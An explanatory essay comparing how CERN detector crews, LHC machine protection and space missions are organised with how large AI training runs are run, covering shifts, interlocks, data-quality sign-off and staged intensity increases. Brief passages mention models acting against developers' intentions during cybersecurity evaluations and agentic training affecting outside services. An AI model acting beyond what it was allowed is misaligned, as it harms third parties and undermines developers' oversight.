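# Particle physics collaborations and space missions as models for organizing large AI training runs

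## What a detector run, a space mission and an AI training run have in common

Particle physics collaborations and space agencies run very expensive equipment to answer open questions. Over several decades they have come to rely on crews that work in shifts, written procedures, formal reviews before a project enters its next phase, and officials outside the project who can stop it. Companies that train large AI models also run expensive equipment for weeks with an uncertain result, and some of the same practices might help them. In *The ATLAS Experiment at CERN*, the CERN physicist Hoecker (2026) presented the lessons of one large physics collaboration to a summit of people who build open-source language models. How well such lessons apply to AI training depends on what each activity involves.

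### A detector run

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, operates the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an underground ring 27 kilometres long in which superconducting magnets steer protons and ions until they collide. Detectors built around the collision points record the particles produced. One detector, ATLAS, is 44 metres long and 25 metres in diameter and weighs about 7,000 tonnes. Its electronics keep one collision in 20,000 and discard the rest.

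In particle physics, a run is a period of years during which the collider delivers collisions and the detectors record them. The LHC's third run ended in June 2026 after four years. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) reports about 40 quadrillion proton collisions in each of the two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. The preparation took far longer than the run. Physicists submitted the letter of intent for ATLAS in 1992 and won approval for construction in 1997, and the collider started in 2008. According to Hoecker, materials and industrial contracts for the detector cost roughly 547 million Swiss francs at 1995 prices, 15 percent over budget, and the full cost, including all salaries, would be two to three times as high.

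ATLAS has about 6,000 members from 177 institutions in 41 countries, down from the 185 institutions listed two years earlier (ATLAS, 2024). The members include about 2,900 scientific authors, 1,300 engineers and technicians and 1,200 doctoral students. Most report to a university or a national institute, and the collaboration typically has no formal line management. A board elects the leadership and sets policy, with one vote for each institute. Members also staff the detector in shifts, day and night. At the end of the third run, the CMS coordinators thanked the volunteers and on-call experts who had kept their detector working, some of whom came to the site at very short notice (CMS, 2026).

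The physicists do not know at the start what the collisions will reveal, such as whether the Higgs boson behaves exactly as theory predicts or whether dark matter particles turn up. They mostly risk losing data and hardware. CMS recorded 92 percent of the collisions that the LHC delivered to it in the third run. Physicists cannot recover the other 8 percent, although later collisions of the same kind can partly make up for them. The hardware also wears out. MIT's *LHC completes Run 3 Proton-Proton collisions* (2026) reports that the inner parts of both ATLAS and CMS began to show radiation damage towards the end of 2024. CERN has since switched the collider off for an upgrade and expects to restart it in 2030.

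### A space mission

A robotic mission usually has one spacecraft and one journey. NASA's Europa Clipper, managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), left Earth in October 2024 for Europa, a moon of Jupiter that probably has a saltwater ocean under its ice. JPL's *Quick Facts* puts the total cost at about $5.2 billion from 2015 to 2034. Flybys of Europa begin in early 2031, after some sixteen years of building and travelling, and observation will last little more than three years. NASA reports that more than 4,000 people had contributed to the mission by launch, when about a thousand were working on it, including over 220 scientists.

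Nobody yet knows whether Jupiter's moon Europa has conditions suitable for life, but the Europa Clipper spacecraft must work as designed because no engineer can reach it after launch. Charged particles trapped in Jupiter's magnetic field can ruin electronics, so the designers put the sensitive parts in a shielded vault and planned orbits that limit the time in the worst regions. On 3 December 2026 the spacecraft swung past Earth to gain speed, with all nine science instruments switched on. JPL's *NASA’s Europa Clipper Zooming by Earth on Way to Jupiter’s Icy Moon* explains that this lets scientists check the readings against what they already know about Earth and lets the teams practise working together. AP's *NASA's Europa Clipper buzzes Earth on its way to Jupiter* adds that the spacecraft will make no further detours before it arrives in 2030.

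The possible loss is far greater when a mission carries a crew. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026 on Artemis II, a test flight of about nine days. Their capsule's type of heat shield had flown on this spacecraft only once before, without a crew in 2022, and had come back pockmarked, according to OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026). Initial inspections after Artemis II found that the shield had lost far less charred material than in 2022, in line with ground tests, according to NASA (2026).

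### An AI training run

A training run is a continuous period of weeks or months in which an AI model is trained on a large computing cluster. The model is a network of simple calculating units, and training changes the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

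The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data. This stage uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The software measures how wrong the predictions are, called the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this step many thousands of times.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models and describes the stages of training in unusual detail. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Because pretraining uses most of the computing power, the team ran small experiments beforehand to settle the main choices. A middle stage followed, with 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and much longer passages.

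The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model acts on tasks, sometimes with software tools, and receives a reward for success. The team trained five separate versions, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each acted in a setting such as a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment) or a search engine, and a program scored the outcome. The team merged the five sets of weights within minutes, tested the result, and used a last round of training on worked examples to fill the gaps the tests exposed. The published material for the six models comprises 58 training runs, so training a model often involves a chain of runs with decisions between them.

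Reinforcement learning also changes what a training run can affect. During pretraining the model only predicts data, but a model that practises with tools may send real requests to other companies' services, alter files or post to the web, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out. Safety limits can interfere with the trial and error the model is meant to learn from.

The stages are linked by the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that engineers can test or use to resume the run. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lists its contents: the weights, the internal state of the training algorithm (about twice the size of the weights), the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the current place in the data. For a model with 20 billion weights, a checkpoint takes up 232 gigabytes. A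 simple save halts training for about 24 seconds, and reloading takes about a minute. Crashes are routine on large clusters, and everything since the last save is lost. According to Foreman, engineers have to "babysit" a run for weeks.

Some problems in a training run come from the learning itself, such as loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the model's prediction error. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reproduces one with only two adjustable numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the loss (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²/2. The loss is zero wherever *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, and these points form the floor of a long curved valley. The curvature across the valley is *w*₁² + *w*₂², which has its minimum of 2 at *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and increases further out. If each training step has size η, the steps overshoot by more and more wherever the curvature exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.95 that limit is 2.11, so nearly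 the whole valley is too steep. In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the two numbers then settle in the short stretch of valley below the limit, at a curvature of 2.01.

Researchers don't yet know whether spikes in large models arise this way, and there are several other explanations. Engineers treat the spikes without knowing the cause. The team behind Google's PaLM model, for example, went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped some of the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the usual remedies address different possible sources of instability without necessarily identifying the one responsible. Spikes can be rare, though. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one in an entire run. Its developers attribute this to very fine-grained monitoring and the corrections it made possible, but they had no run without the monitoring for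 comparison.

Staff numbers for such a run are hard to establish at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws on private conversations with leaders at these companies, calls the structure of their training teams a closely guarded secret. It recommends keeping the core group small even as the company grows, and says managers should expect failed runs and not overreact to them. Large pretraining runs happen a few times a year, while work on the later stages can go on almost continuously. For Tülu 3, a mid-sized project at the research institute Ai2 that covered only the later stages, a team of just over twenty authors evaluated about a thousand checkpoints in four months.

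Evaluation, the testing of a model's abilities and behaviour, therefore begins long before training ends. It still makes sense to distinguish training, testing, internal use and release, because a developer can decide on each separately. A company can let its own staff use a model without offering it to anyone else, and it can give customers access without giving them the weights. After training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic decided to give it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because of the model's large gain in abilities. Testing also carries risks. In its report on two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

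### Exploratory and operational work

Work is exploratory when its result is unknown, and operational when people must keep equipment within known limits. A project can be both on the same day. A shift crew at CMS keeps voltages and temperatures within acceptable limits without knowing whether the next hour's collisions will contain something new. Artemis II tested a spacecraft while four people's lives depended on it.

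The same equipment can be the instrument at one time and the object of study at another, as the LHC shows. Its crews normally try to avoid quenches, in which a magnet suddenly stops being superconducting. But Mikulec, Argyropoulos and Velotti (2026), in *Accelerator Report*, announced a short campaign of deliberate quenches, along with high-intensity tests, for the last weeks before the shutdown.

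AI training mixes the two in a similar way. Keeping thousands of chips in step and saving checkpoints is operational work. Some of the learning has become predictable too. Four K2-Horizon models that differed almost tenfold in size followed nearly identical loss curves once the team had put them on a common scale. The surprises came later, when the team applied its mathematics training to the smallest model and the variety of the model's output collapsed. The team then switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding. Surprises can also come at the start of training. On Argonne's supercomputer, training at 2 billion weights ran to completion, and two runs at 20 billion were still advancing in August 2026, having processed 13 and 3 percent of their planned data. But at 80 billion, three different training algorithms broke down within 14 steps, and one of them used about 6,100 node-hours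 (hours of work by one of the cluster's machines). Foreman blames the combination of the number format and the model's width.

Physicists, too, find it hard to move from development to large-scale production. Hoecker warns that curiosity-driven researchers often start the transition too late, and that industrial project management can clash with academic culture.

### Three purposes of borrowing

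A developer might look to CERN and NASA for help with three different goals. It may want to keep its equipment running, with fewer interruptions and quicker recovery. It may want to contain hazards, so that a fault or an unexpected action by the model does no damage beyond the run. Or it may want a decision process that others have reason to trust, with rules for who may start the next stage, on what evidence, and who can refuse. A practice that helps with one goal can be useless for another. Automatic restarts, for example, save computing time even if nobody has checked what the model was doing when the job stopped.

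The evidence on keeping equipment running consists of operating records, such as CMS's 92 percent figure, and the training logs that open projects publish. These record what happened but give little evidence of what would have happened under a different routine. Interconnects' recommendations also come from experience, but they are harder to check because most of the conversations behind them were off the record.

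The evidence on how physics collaborations and space missions contain hazards comes from written rules and accident investigations. The investigations are more informative because they can show whether people followed the rules and whether following them would have helped. However, accidents are few, and investigators already know the outcome when they assess what happened. For AI, the evidence comes from developers' safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if they find them, and from incident reports that the companies write about themselves.

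Trustworthy decisions are the hardest to measure. Charters and review procedures describe how people should decide, but people may not follow them. Hoecker says that expert reviews must be able to recommend stopping or restructuring a project, and that they do so too rarely. Field studies and controlled trials can isolate the effect of a single practice, such as a checklist or a structured handover, but often in workplaces very different from accelerators or AI companies, such as hospitals. Other arguments rely on analogy and are only as strong as the similarity between the cases. Even basic facts about the leading AI companies are often missing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated, and least about those that companies use only internally.

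## How CERN's detector crews work

ATLAS and CMS publish far more about their daily operation than AI companies do about their training teams. Technical papers, slides for newcomers and shifters' accounts show who sits in the control room, who may change a setting and how much data the crews lose. These sources date from 2008 to 2026, and the crews changed during that time, so the year of each source matters.

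### A day in the control room

A crew's day depends on the accelerator. LHC operators fill the ring with particles, accelerate them and declare "stable beams" once collisions are steady. The beams can then circulate for many hours, until the operators or a fault remove them. Physicists call this period a fill. The crew in the control room changes every eight hours.

*Commissioning of the CMS Experiment and the Cosmic Run at Four Tesla* (2009) describes a central crew of five at CMS in 2008. The shift leader was responsible for the safety of people and equipment and carried out the run plan. The data acquisition operator started the readout electronics and controlled the recording, a job that ATLAS calls run control. The trigger operator configured the trigger, which is the electronics and software that choose which collisions to keep. The data quality shifter checked plots of the incoming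 data for gaps and oddities, and a fifth person handled detector safety. Another 10 to 14 people each watched one part of the detector.

ATLAS has a separate "shift leader in matters of safety" (SLIMOS), who makes sure that services such as cooling keep working. *Defining the SLIMOS role* (Jimenez, 2008) reports that about 15 physicists trained for the post over Christmas. Each worked a full day shift and twice walked a fixed route through the cavern looking for problems. The trainees restarted equipment after a few minor cooling failures. LHCb, a smaller experiment at the same collider, gives the safety role to its shift leader instead. According to LHCb's notes for its two central shifters, *Data Manager & Shift Leader for Run 3*, safety alarms take precedence over the leader's other tasks.

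Blog posts from 2018 by two CMS members, Massironi and Nourbakhsh, describe the daily routine. Nourbakhsh, a shift leader, arrives at 6:45 for the morning shift and gets an update from the outgoing leader. Once the rest of the crew is in place, Nourbakhsh checks that everyone knows what happened on the previous shift and passes on any special instructions. LHCb's handover rules are more explicit. The outgoing leader writes a logbook summary in a set format, covering what happened and what remains to be done. If the next shifter is more than 15 minutes late, the person on duty calls the run chief. None of these accounts measures whether a good handover prevents errors.

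*Technical Coordination and Run Coordination in CMS*, a set of slides for new CMS members by Schwick, Goy Lopez and colleagues, describes two morning meetings. At 8:30, a run coordinator hears about the collider's problems and plans in the accelerator's control centre. Run coordinators are responsible for a detector's data-taking over a set period and for its link with the accelerator, and at CMS they also write the procedures that the shift crew follows. At 9:30, experts on every component review the last 24 hours, note new problems, follow up old ones and agree on a plan for the next day.

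The run field manager chairs the second meeting and fits the teams' requests into one plan. One team may want to take measurements between fills, while another needs the detector to keep recording cosmic rays so it can align its sensors. Massironi, who held this post, compares the work to playing Tetris. Each manager oversees the work for about two weeks and then briefs a successor. The shift leader adapts the plan when something goes wrong, which according to Nourbakhsh is most of the time.

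Serious faults are often easier to handle, because the list of actions is clear and the leader knows which expert to wake. Nourbakhsh has more trouble with unusual readings that may not matter. The leader then questions the crew in turn about alarms, data plots and trigger rates, and can call the field manager as a last resort. LHCb's notes give a fixed order for calls: the on-call expert for the component up to three times, then the run chief, then the run coordinator.

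The people in the control room are only a small part of the workforce. In 2023, 18 people were on shift every day for the ATLAS trigger alone (Lundberg, *Keeping ATLAS Running*, 2023). Their colleagues on call cover areas including software releases, trigger settings and individual types of particle. In 2009, an ATLAS planner estimated that control room tasks made up only about 13 percent of the work of operating the experiment (ATLAS e-News, *Category 1*, 2009).

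### Changing a setting and stopping

Shifters work mostly with settings that someone else has prepared. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes an on-call expert who prepares the list of trigger selections and a shifter at the trigger desk who provides the configuration the session needs. Another expert collects and reviews software changes, which go through automatic tests every night. A third runs the new software on a large sample of data to find errors. An ATLAS run manager wrote in 2015 about staying late to make sure all parameters were correct, because several people have to check every configuration.

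The main configuration stays fixed during a recording session. Any edit creates a new configuration with its own number, and the database keeps every configuration that ATLAS has used to record data. Physicists can therefore look up exactly which rules selected a given collision, even years later.

Some settings have to change during a session. When the rate is too high, the crew can thin out a selection by keeping, say, one event in ten. In ATLAS e-News' *Diary of a Shifter* (2008), the physicist Monica Dunford describes this as one of the shift leader's tough decisions. Software makes other changes automatically within set limits. For example, it updates the value for the beam's position if the beam has moved by more than 10 percent of its width and the movement is statistically significant. Each change takes effect at the start of a new block of data, usually about a minute long, and the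 database records which settings applied to which block.

Recording is sometimes too easy to stop. Dunford was checking email on one shift when the calorimeter in her charge stopped data-taking, and the shift leader came over to say, "Your system is killing the run." Stopping the beam is more serious, and much of it is automated. CMS's monitors continuously measure stray particles from the beam and trigger a beam abort if the level becomes dangerous. The innermost detectors are the most exposed, and the crew may switch on the silicon tracker's high voltage only when the level is low enough. The team that runs these monitors reports to CMS's technical coordinators, while the run coordinators are responsible for delivering data efficiently. People can also request a stop. According to LHCb's notes, the shift leader should call the accelerator's control centre and request a beam dump if the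 cavern's smoke detectors raise a full alarm.

Restarting can require more authority than stopping. If LHCb's beam monitor has removed the beam and needs rearming, the shifter must first call the run coordinator. After an automatic power cut, the shift leader needs approval from the run chief and the relevant experts before restoring power.

Such an interlock, a device that automatically stops or prevents operation when a measured condition is unsafe, can also trip unnecessarily. During CMS's month of cosmic-ray recording in 2008, a leak detector with a badly adjusted threshold shut down the magnet three times, and the experiment lost at least eight hours at full field. Staff then raised the threshold. Schwick and colleagues joke that people shout at the technical coordinators when the monitors dump the beam without an obvious reason, so there is some social pressure against false alarms.

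### Deciding which data are good

The crew's judgement of data quality during the shift is the first of several. *ATLAS data quality operations and performance for 2015–2018 data-taking* (2019) describes the procedure. While the detector is recording, software compares plots of the new data with plots from an earlier session that had no problems, and marks each new plot green, yellow or red. Shifters use these marks to find faults before much data is lost.

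After the session, experts examine a small sample of the data together with special calibration data. They usually have 48 hours to correct the calibrations and mark bursts of noise, some of which last only milliseconds. Detector experts can ask to delay processing of the full dataset until they have resolved a problem, though they rarely need to. Full processing takes another day or two, and the experts then check everything again.

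ATLAS keeps its records of defects separate from its decisions about which data to use. Experts, or sometimes a program, enter each defect in a database with the time, the name of whoever entered it and a comment. In the second run, the experts had about 450 types of defect to choose from. A separate set of rules determines which defects make data unusable. The result is the Good Runs List, which names every block of data that physicists may use in their analyses. Experts can revise a defect's entry when they understand it better, and old versions remain available. Later processing sometimes recovers rejected data.

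This arrangement gives the final decision to people who are not responsible for keeping the detector running at the time. The check is still internal, because specialists assess data from their own part of the detector. Other groups assess the reconstructed particles, which depend on several parts at once and can reveal faults that a single team might miss.

### Crews without a common employer

Shifters and experts come from many institutes, and a run coordinator usually has no power to hire, promote or dismiss them. At ATLAS, a board with one vote for each institute elects the leadership and elects or endorses the people in charge of detector systems and other activities, according to Hoecker. At CMS, institutes with at least three physicists who pay towards running costs have equal votes. Run coordinators can also be elected, as the coordinator of ALICE, the fourth large LHC experiment,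 was in 2013, according to PH Newsletter's *Focus on the Run Coordinators of the LHC Experiments*.

Wells (2022) explains in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* that the institutes operate each experiment jointly, and that memoranda between CERN and their funding agencies set out who is responsible for what. The institutes share the annual costs according to how many authors with a doctorate they have. Hoecker puts these costs at about 21 million Swiss francs for ATLAS.

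Authorship is the main formal incentive for individuals. The collaborations publish under a joint name with long alphabetical author lists, and the ATLAS paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson had 2,932 authors. The current rules on CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website* require new members to spend at least a year in the collaboration as a doctoral student or scientist and to complete six months of service work, or four if they registered after 1 July 2025. Physicists and engineers must also have paid their share of the running costs. Members who meet the conditions become authors automatically unless the head of their institute's team withholds this status.

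CMS uses an institute's number of doctoral-level authors to set both its payment and the amount of service it must do, including central shifts. Institutes can request a document with the details.

ATLAS shift quotas have varied by year and institute. For 2016, *OTP Overview* lists a quota of 456 shifts for the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich, or about 14 for each of its 32 authors. Night and weekend shifts in the control room each counted as 1.3 shifts. At Liverpool in 2011, Hayward asked staff for 27 shifts, first-year students for 24, and second- and third-year students for 40 (*LiverpoolAtlasShifts*). The two institutes' figures are not directly comparable, but Liverpool's show how much of the load can fall on students.

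Under ATLAS's 2009 rules, institutes could not replace control room duty with easier work from home. Shifters could work at most six days in a row. Anyone taking a night shift needed to have recently worked a day or evening shift, so they would not keep waking the experts with basic questions.

Training varies with the post. In 2023, CMS was offering monthly tutorials to data quality shifters, who could work at the detector, at a remote centre or elsewhere, according to *CMS DQM-DC operations and performance during Run3 data-taking* (Javaid, 2023). ATLAS's computing coordinators serve for a week and first complete a shadow shift, in which they follow the current coordinator. *Computing shifts to monitor ATLAS distributed computing infrastructure and operations* (Adam, Barberis and colleagues, 2016) found that the role reduced the load on experts but took a long time to learn.

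Formal duties do not guarantee that someone takes every shift. ATLAS (2022), a presentation on the experiment's computing operations, reports about 80 percent coverage of the round-the-clock monitoring shifts. Members also have other reasons to volunteer. Schwick and colleagues tell newcomers that shift work helps them understand what can go wrong with the data they later analyse. It is unclear how much of the work depends on authorship and how much on curiosity or loyalty.

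### The operating record

The usual measure of a crew's success is recording efficiency, the share of delivered collisions that the detector records. ATLAS counts collisions as delivered from when stable beams are declared until it switches off its sensitive parts before a beam dump or a beam study. A collision counts as recorded if the detector was ready for it, even if the trigger then discarded it. Time without beam does not count. In a record week in autumn 2025, the LHC had stable beams for almost 75 percent of the time, and ATLAS recorded 96.1 percent of the delivered collisions.

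ATLAS had a recording efficiency of more than 95 percent in 2025, its best year of the third run, according to *LHC Run3 Operations* (Iizawa, 2025). CMS (2026) reports 92 percent, but for the whole run, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For the third run up to December 2025, ATLAS had recorded 301 of 319 inverse femtobarns (a unit for amounts of collision data), or 94 percent, and CMS had recorded just over 91 percent.

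Recorded data must still pass the quality checks. ATLAS certified 95.6 percent of its recorded proton data from 2015 to 2018, so physicists could use about 91 percent of what the collider had delivered. In 2024 it certified only 93.8 percent, largely because the magnets were not always at full field. In 2025, up to early October, it certified 97.6 percent.

Part of the loss is intentional. Some parts of ATLAS raise their high voltage only after stable beams begin, because they would be at risk earlier, and the readout pauses briefly to protect itself when the rate is high. These pauses make it difficult to compare years. ATLAS's recording efficiency rose from about 94 percent in 2015 to 97 percent in 2018, then stood at 94.2 percent in 2024. EP News' *ATLAS Operations* points out that the collision rate fell steadily during each fill in 2018, but stayed at its maximum for about half the fill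 in 2024. The detector was under heavier load in 2024, so the lower figure need not mean the crew did worse.

The efficiency figures show that thousands of people from separate institutes can keep a very complex machine recording for more than nine-tenths of the time that it has collisions to record. It is unclear how much of this is due to the morning meeting, the logbook or any other single practice, mainly because the large LHC experiments all have shift crews, on-call experts and run coordinators, which leaves no comparison group. Efficiency tends to improve during a run, but experience, repairs and better software all contribute. The difference in efficiency between ATLAS and CMS is little evidence of which is better organised, since their hardware differs as well.

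Records of individual faults are more useful for improving the routine. A CMS tool described in *Web Based Monitoring in the CMS Experiment at CERN* (2014) automatically detects every gap in data-taking, and the crew then enters the cause, so managers can see which causes lose the most time. Iizawa lists some recent ATLAS incidents. In one, someone accidentally shut down the run control system, and ATLAS lost 30 minutes of data. In another, part of the muon detector did not recover fully after a power cut, and nobody noticed. A broken lift then delayed access to it, and ATLAS lost six hours of data.

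### Automatic recovery from repeated faults

Physicists were automating recovery from faults before the LHC existed. At DØ, a detector at Fermilab, small, easily fixed faults stopped the recording for 30 to 120 seconds every ten minutes. *The DZERO DAQ/Online Monitoring System and Applications, Including an Active Auto-recovery Tool* notes that the length of a stop depended strongly on how awake the shifters were. The team wrote a program that recognised specific faults and restarted the system. It announced each action aloud in the control room so that it and the shifter would not work against each other.

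ATLAS automated its repairs in a similar way. When Symmetry, a particle physics magazine, visited one night in November 2012, small components had problems about once an hour, and software fixed almost all of them immediately. The shift supervisor recalled that at first "everything went wrong and you had to do it by hand". Over the years, people had noticed which faults recurred and had written a remedy for each.

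*Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) describes a tool that checks monitoring data against a set of rules, identifies all common data-taking problems and starts a recovery where one is known. According to *The LHCb upgrade I* (2023), LHCb has automated all its standard procedures and, where possible, error recovery. There is some evidence that automation reduces data loss. *The CMS ECAL Trigger and DAQ system* (2018) reports that automatic recovery cut the data lost because of problems in CMS's electromagnetic calorimeter, and that the team extended it to more types of fault in 2017. This compares one detector over time, so other improvements may have helped.

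Crews shrank over the same period. ATLAS had more than 20 people on shift in its main control room in 2008, nine on that night in 2012 and six permanent shifters in the summer of 2015. CMS had 15 to 19 people in 2008 and around ten in 2018. Automation was probably one reason, but the early crews were also larger because they were still getting a new detector to work.

The faults that remain are often new or rare, and fixing them takes someone who understands the equipment. EP News mentions software bugs that lay dormant for years before causing trouble at ATLAS. It also reports that the specialists who designed or built the systems are retiring, and that their successors learn the job partly by dealing with problems as they arise.

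## How the Large Hadron Collider raises its beam intensity in steps

The LHC's operators never go straight to full intensity after a winter stop, because a fault that sends the beam off course can destroy equipment. They start with a few bunches of protons and raise the number over several weeks, pausing at planned hold points until experts have signed off a set of checks.

Each bunch holds more than 100 billion protons, and a full beam has about 2,400 bunches. In 2023 each beam stored up to about 430 megajoules, a record at the time (Wiesner, Solfaroli Camillocci and colleagues, 2024, *Intensity Ramp-Up 2024*). By 2025 the stored energy had reached 490 megajoules (Wenninger, Buffat and colleagues, 2026, *Obtaining a record luminosity production in the Large Hadron Collider in 2025*). The design value was 360 megajoules, which *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC* (Wenninger) equates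 to 80 kilograms of explosives. About 10 millijoules per cubic centimetre is enough to quench one of the superconducting magnets.

### Automatic protection

At CERN, "machine protection" means the systems, people and procedures that keep the beam from damaging the accelerator. The fastest part is automatic. When Wenninger described the beam interlock system in 2014, it had 189 inputs from sources including magnet circuits, vacuum valves, the experiments, about 4,000 monitors that detect stray particles, and buttons in the control room. Signals run around the ring in both directions so that a request to remove the beam reaches the dump system by the shortest route.

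Fast magnets then push the beam out of the ring during a 3-microsecond gap that the operators keep free of particles. The whole process takes at most about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the beam. The beam ends in a 10-metre-long carbon block, the only part of the LHC that can absorb it. Other magnets sweep the beam across the block, because a beam that hit a single spot could drill a hole several metres deep.

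Operators need to switch off some interlocks while they set up the machine, and CERN allows this only when the beam is too weak to do damage. To find the limit, physicists fired protons at 450 GeV, the energy at which they enter the LHC, into a stack of copper, steel and zinc plates. The copper was damaged by 2 × 10¹² protons or more. CERN set the limit at 5 × 10¹¹ protons for this energy and lowered it in proportion to *E*⁻¹·⁷ for higher energies *E*. At 4,000 GeV the limit is 1.2 × 10¹⁰ protons, about a ninth of a normal bunch. This proved too strict, because some instruments gave reliable readings only with normal bunches. CERN then added a relaxed limit that lets operators switch off certain interlocks with two or three normal bunches at full energy. Every interlock is active when the beam exceeds the limit in use.

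Under a separate rule for injection, operators can send only a weak probe bunch into an empty ring. They can inject more only while some beam is already circulating, because a circulating beam shows that the magnets are set roughly correctly.

After every dump, the system blocks injection until software has collected and analysed the data and the operators have signed the result. If the software finds a critical problem, only a machine protection expert can lift the block. Within a few days, the experts also review all dumps from above injection energy again, independently of the operators.

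These protections reduce running time. In 2012 the operators ended only one fill in three, and the protection systems ended the rest. Faults in the protection systems caused about 14 percent of all beam dumps. But no failure that led to beam loss damaged any component during the LHC's first run.

### The plan for 2024

Interlocks react to faults within a fraction of a second, but the protection systems can have defects. Raising the intensity in steps gives experts a chance to find these defects while the beam still stores little energy. It also exposes problems that appear only at higher intensities, such as overheating. For 2024, Wiesner and colleagues proposed starting with 3 or 12 bunches, then increasing to 75, 400, 800, 1,200, 1,800 and 2,400 before filling the machine completely.

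At the planned 1.6 × 10¹¹ protons per bunch and a beam energy of 6.8 TeV, each bunch carries about 0.17 megajoules. Three bunches store half a megajoule, 75 store 13 megajoules, 400 store 70 and 2,400 store about 420. The early steps multiply the stored energy five- or sixfold, while the step from 1,800 to 2,400 bunches raises it by only a third. But the late steps add the most energy, about 100 megajoules each.

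At each step, the crew must complete at least two fills totaling at least 15 hours of stable beams. Both fills must go through the full range of beam sizes at the collision points. In any one fill, the crew may increase either the total number of bunches or the number injected at a time, but not both. The filling schemes in CERN's *Intensity ramp-up in 2025* mostly follow this rule. For example, the first fill with about 800 bunches uses injections of 72 bunches, and only later fills use 144. The increase from 75 to 400 bunches is an exception because the injections also grow, from 12 to 36 bunches.

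Experts then complete a checklist of about 100 tasks covering nine systems: magnet powering, interlocks, the radio-frequency system that accelerates the beam, beam instruments, collimators (blocks that catch stray particles), orbit control, injection, the beam dump, and the heating of equipment. One to four named people are responsible for each system, and some people cover two systems.

*Update of machine-protection checklists for intensity ramp-up and cruise* (Wiesner, Hernalsteins et al., 2022) lists the tasks. Many require "no unexplained" quench, beam dump or vacuum activity, so a quench need not hold up the next step if the experts know why it happened. Other tasks have numerical limits, such as keeping expected beam losses at injection at least 30 percent below the level that triggers an interlock. One task is to confirm that there have been no near misses in the interlock systems.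 For the 2022 version, the experts kept about 85 tasks and added or changed about 15. They filled in shared spreadsheets, because CERN had paused work on a web-based tool for lack of resources.

### The restricted Machine Protection Panel

Two panels oversee the process. The Machine Protection Panel brings together all the teams concerned to discuss the year's plan. It endorsed the 2024 plan on 8 March 2024, according to CERN's *244th Machine Protection Panel Meeting (LHC)* (2024). A smaller group, the restricted Machine Protection Panel, makes urgent decisions, including whether to go on to the next step. It checks the experts' completed checklists first.

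Under the mandate in CERN's *Restricted Machine Protection Panel (rMPP)*, the smaller panel judges whether the protection systems are ready for more beam and sets the conditions for each increase, such as the number of bunches and the total intensity. It must record all its decisions. It also approves experiments on the accelerator that affect machine protection, especially those outside normal operating limits. The panel reports to the LHC Machine Committee, which gives final endorsement to proposals to raise the intensity.

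The panel represents the main protection systems, the accelerator's operators and the physics coordinators, so people who want more collisions take part in the decision. Wenninger notes that experts generally test their own systems during commissioning, while one machine protection expert checks that they have done all the tests. The panel's recommendations went to CERN's management, which accepted almost all of them. So the process relies more on colleagues checking one another than on an outside authority.

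The panels can also approve an increase but leave the upper limit for the committee to change. In October 2025, a damaged part kept one beam at a lower intensity. According to CERN (2025), the Machine Protection Panel agreed to raise the other beam towards 1.7 × 10¹¹ protons per bunch but kept a cap of 1.75 × 10¹¹, which only the LHC Machine Committee could change.

### Faults found along the way

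In 2022 the crews found faults at every step. *Proposal for 2023 Intensity Ramp-Up* (Wiesner, Solfaroli Camillocci and colleagues, 2023) reports five faults between the first bunches and 75 bunches, then seven to nine in each of the six later stages, with no decline as the machine approached full intensity.

The faults were of very different kinds:

- Before 75 bunches, a problem with the data recorded after a dump blocked the automatic check of the dump system.
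- Between 75 and 300, a connection from a beam loss monitor in the tunnel to the surface lost its backup.
- Between 600 and 900, the experts found that an instrument watching the particle-free gap was wrong by a factor of four.
- Between 1,200 and 1,800, a temperature probe caused several beam dumps, and the experts adjusted its threshold.

In 2023 a drop in radio-frequency voltage caused beam losses with only 12 bunches. At 900 bunches, too many particles leaked past the collimators, so the experts moved one collimator back and repeated the validation. At 1,800 bunches, they found that the beam position monitors' calibration for trains of bunches had not been applied correctly. The same error had happened before, and CERN added a software interlock to catch it.

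These records are a good reason to check at every intensity level, because a defect like the wrong reading of the particle-free gap can go unnoticed until a beam dump goes wrong. They don't show how much damage the steps prevented, since many of the faults were minor, the crews might have noticed some of them anyway, and some, such as missing data, could have appeared at any intensity.

Some parts failed after the checks. In 2023, once the main ramp-up was over, the beam overheated a contact in a vacuum module and damaged the spring that held it in place. *Preparation of the 2026 LHC High-Intensity Tests in View of HL-LHC* (Kostoglou, Antuono and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure spikes, beam losses and dumps that followed. CERN had to interrupt operation to replace the module, and eventually switched about 100 modules to a new design. A different type of module failed in a similar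 way in 2025. As CERN noted that October, parts can break even at constant intensity, so a successful test at a given level does not guarantee that they will last.

### What the steps cost

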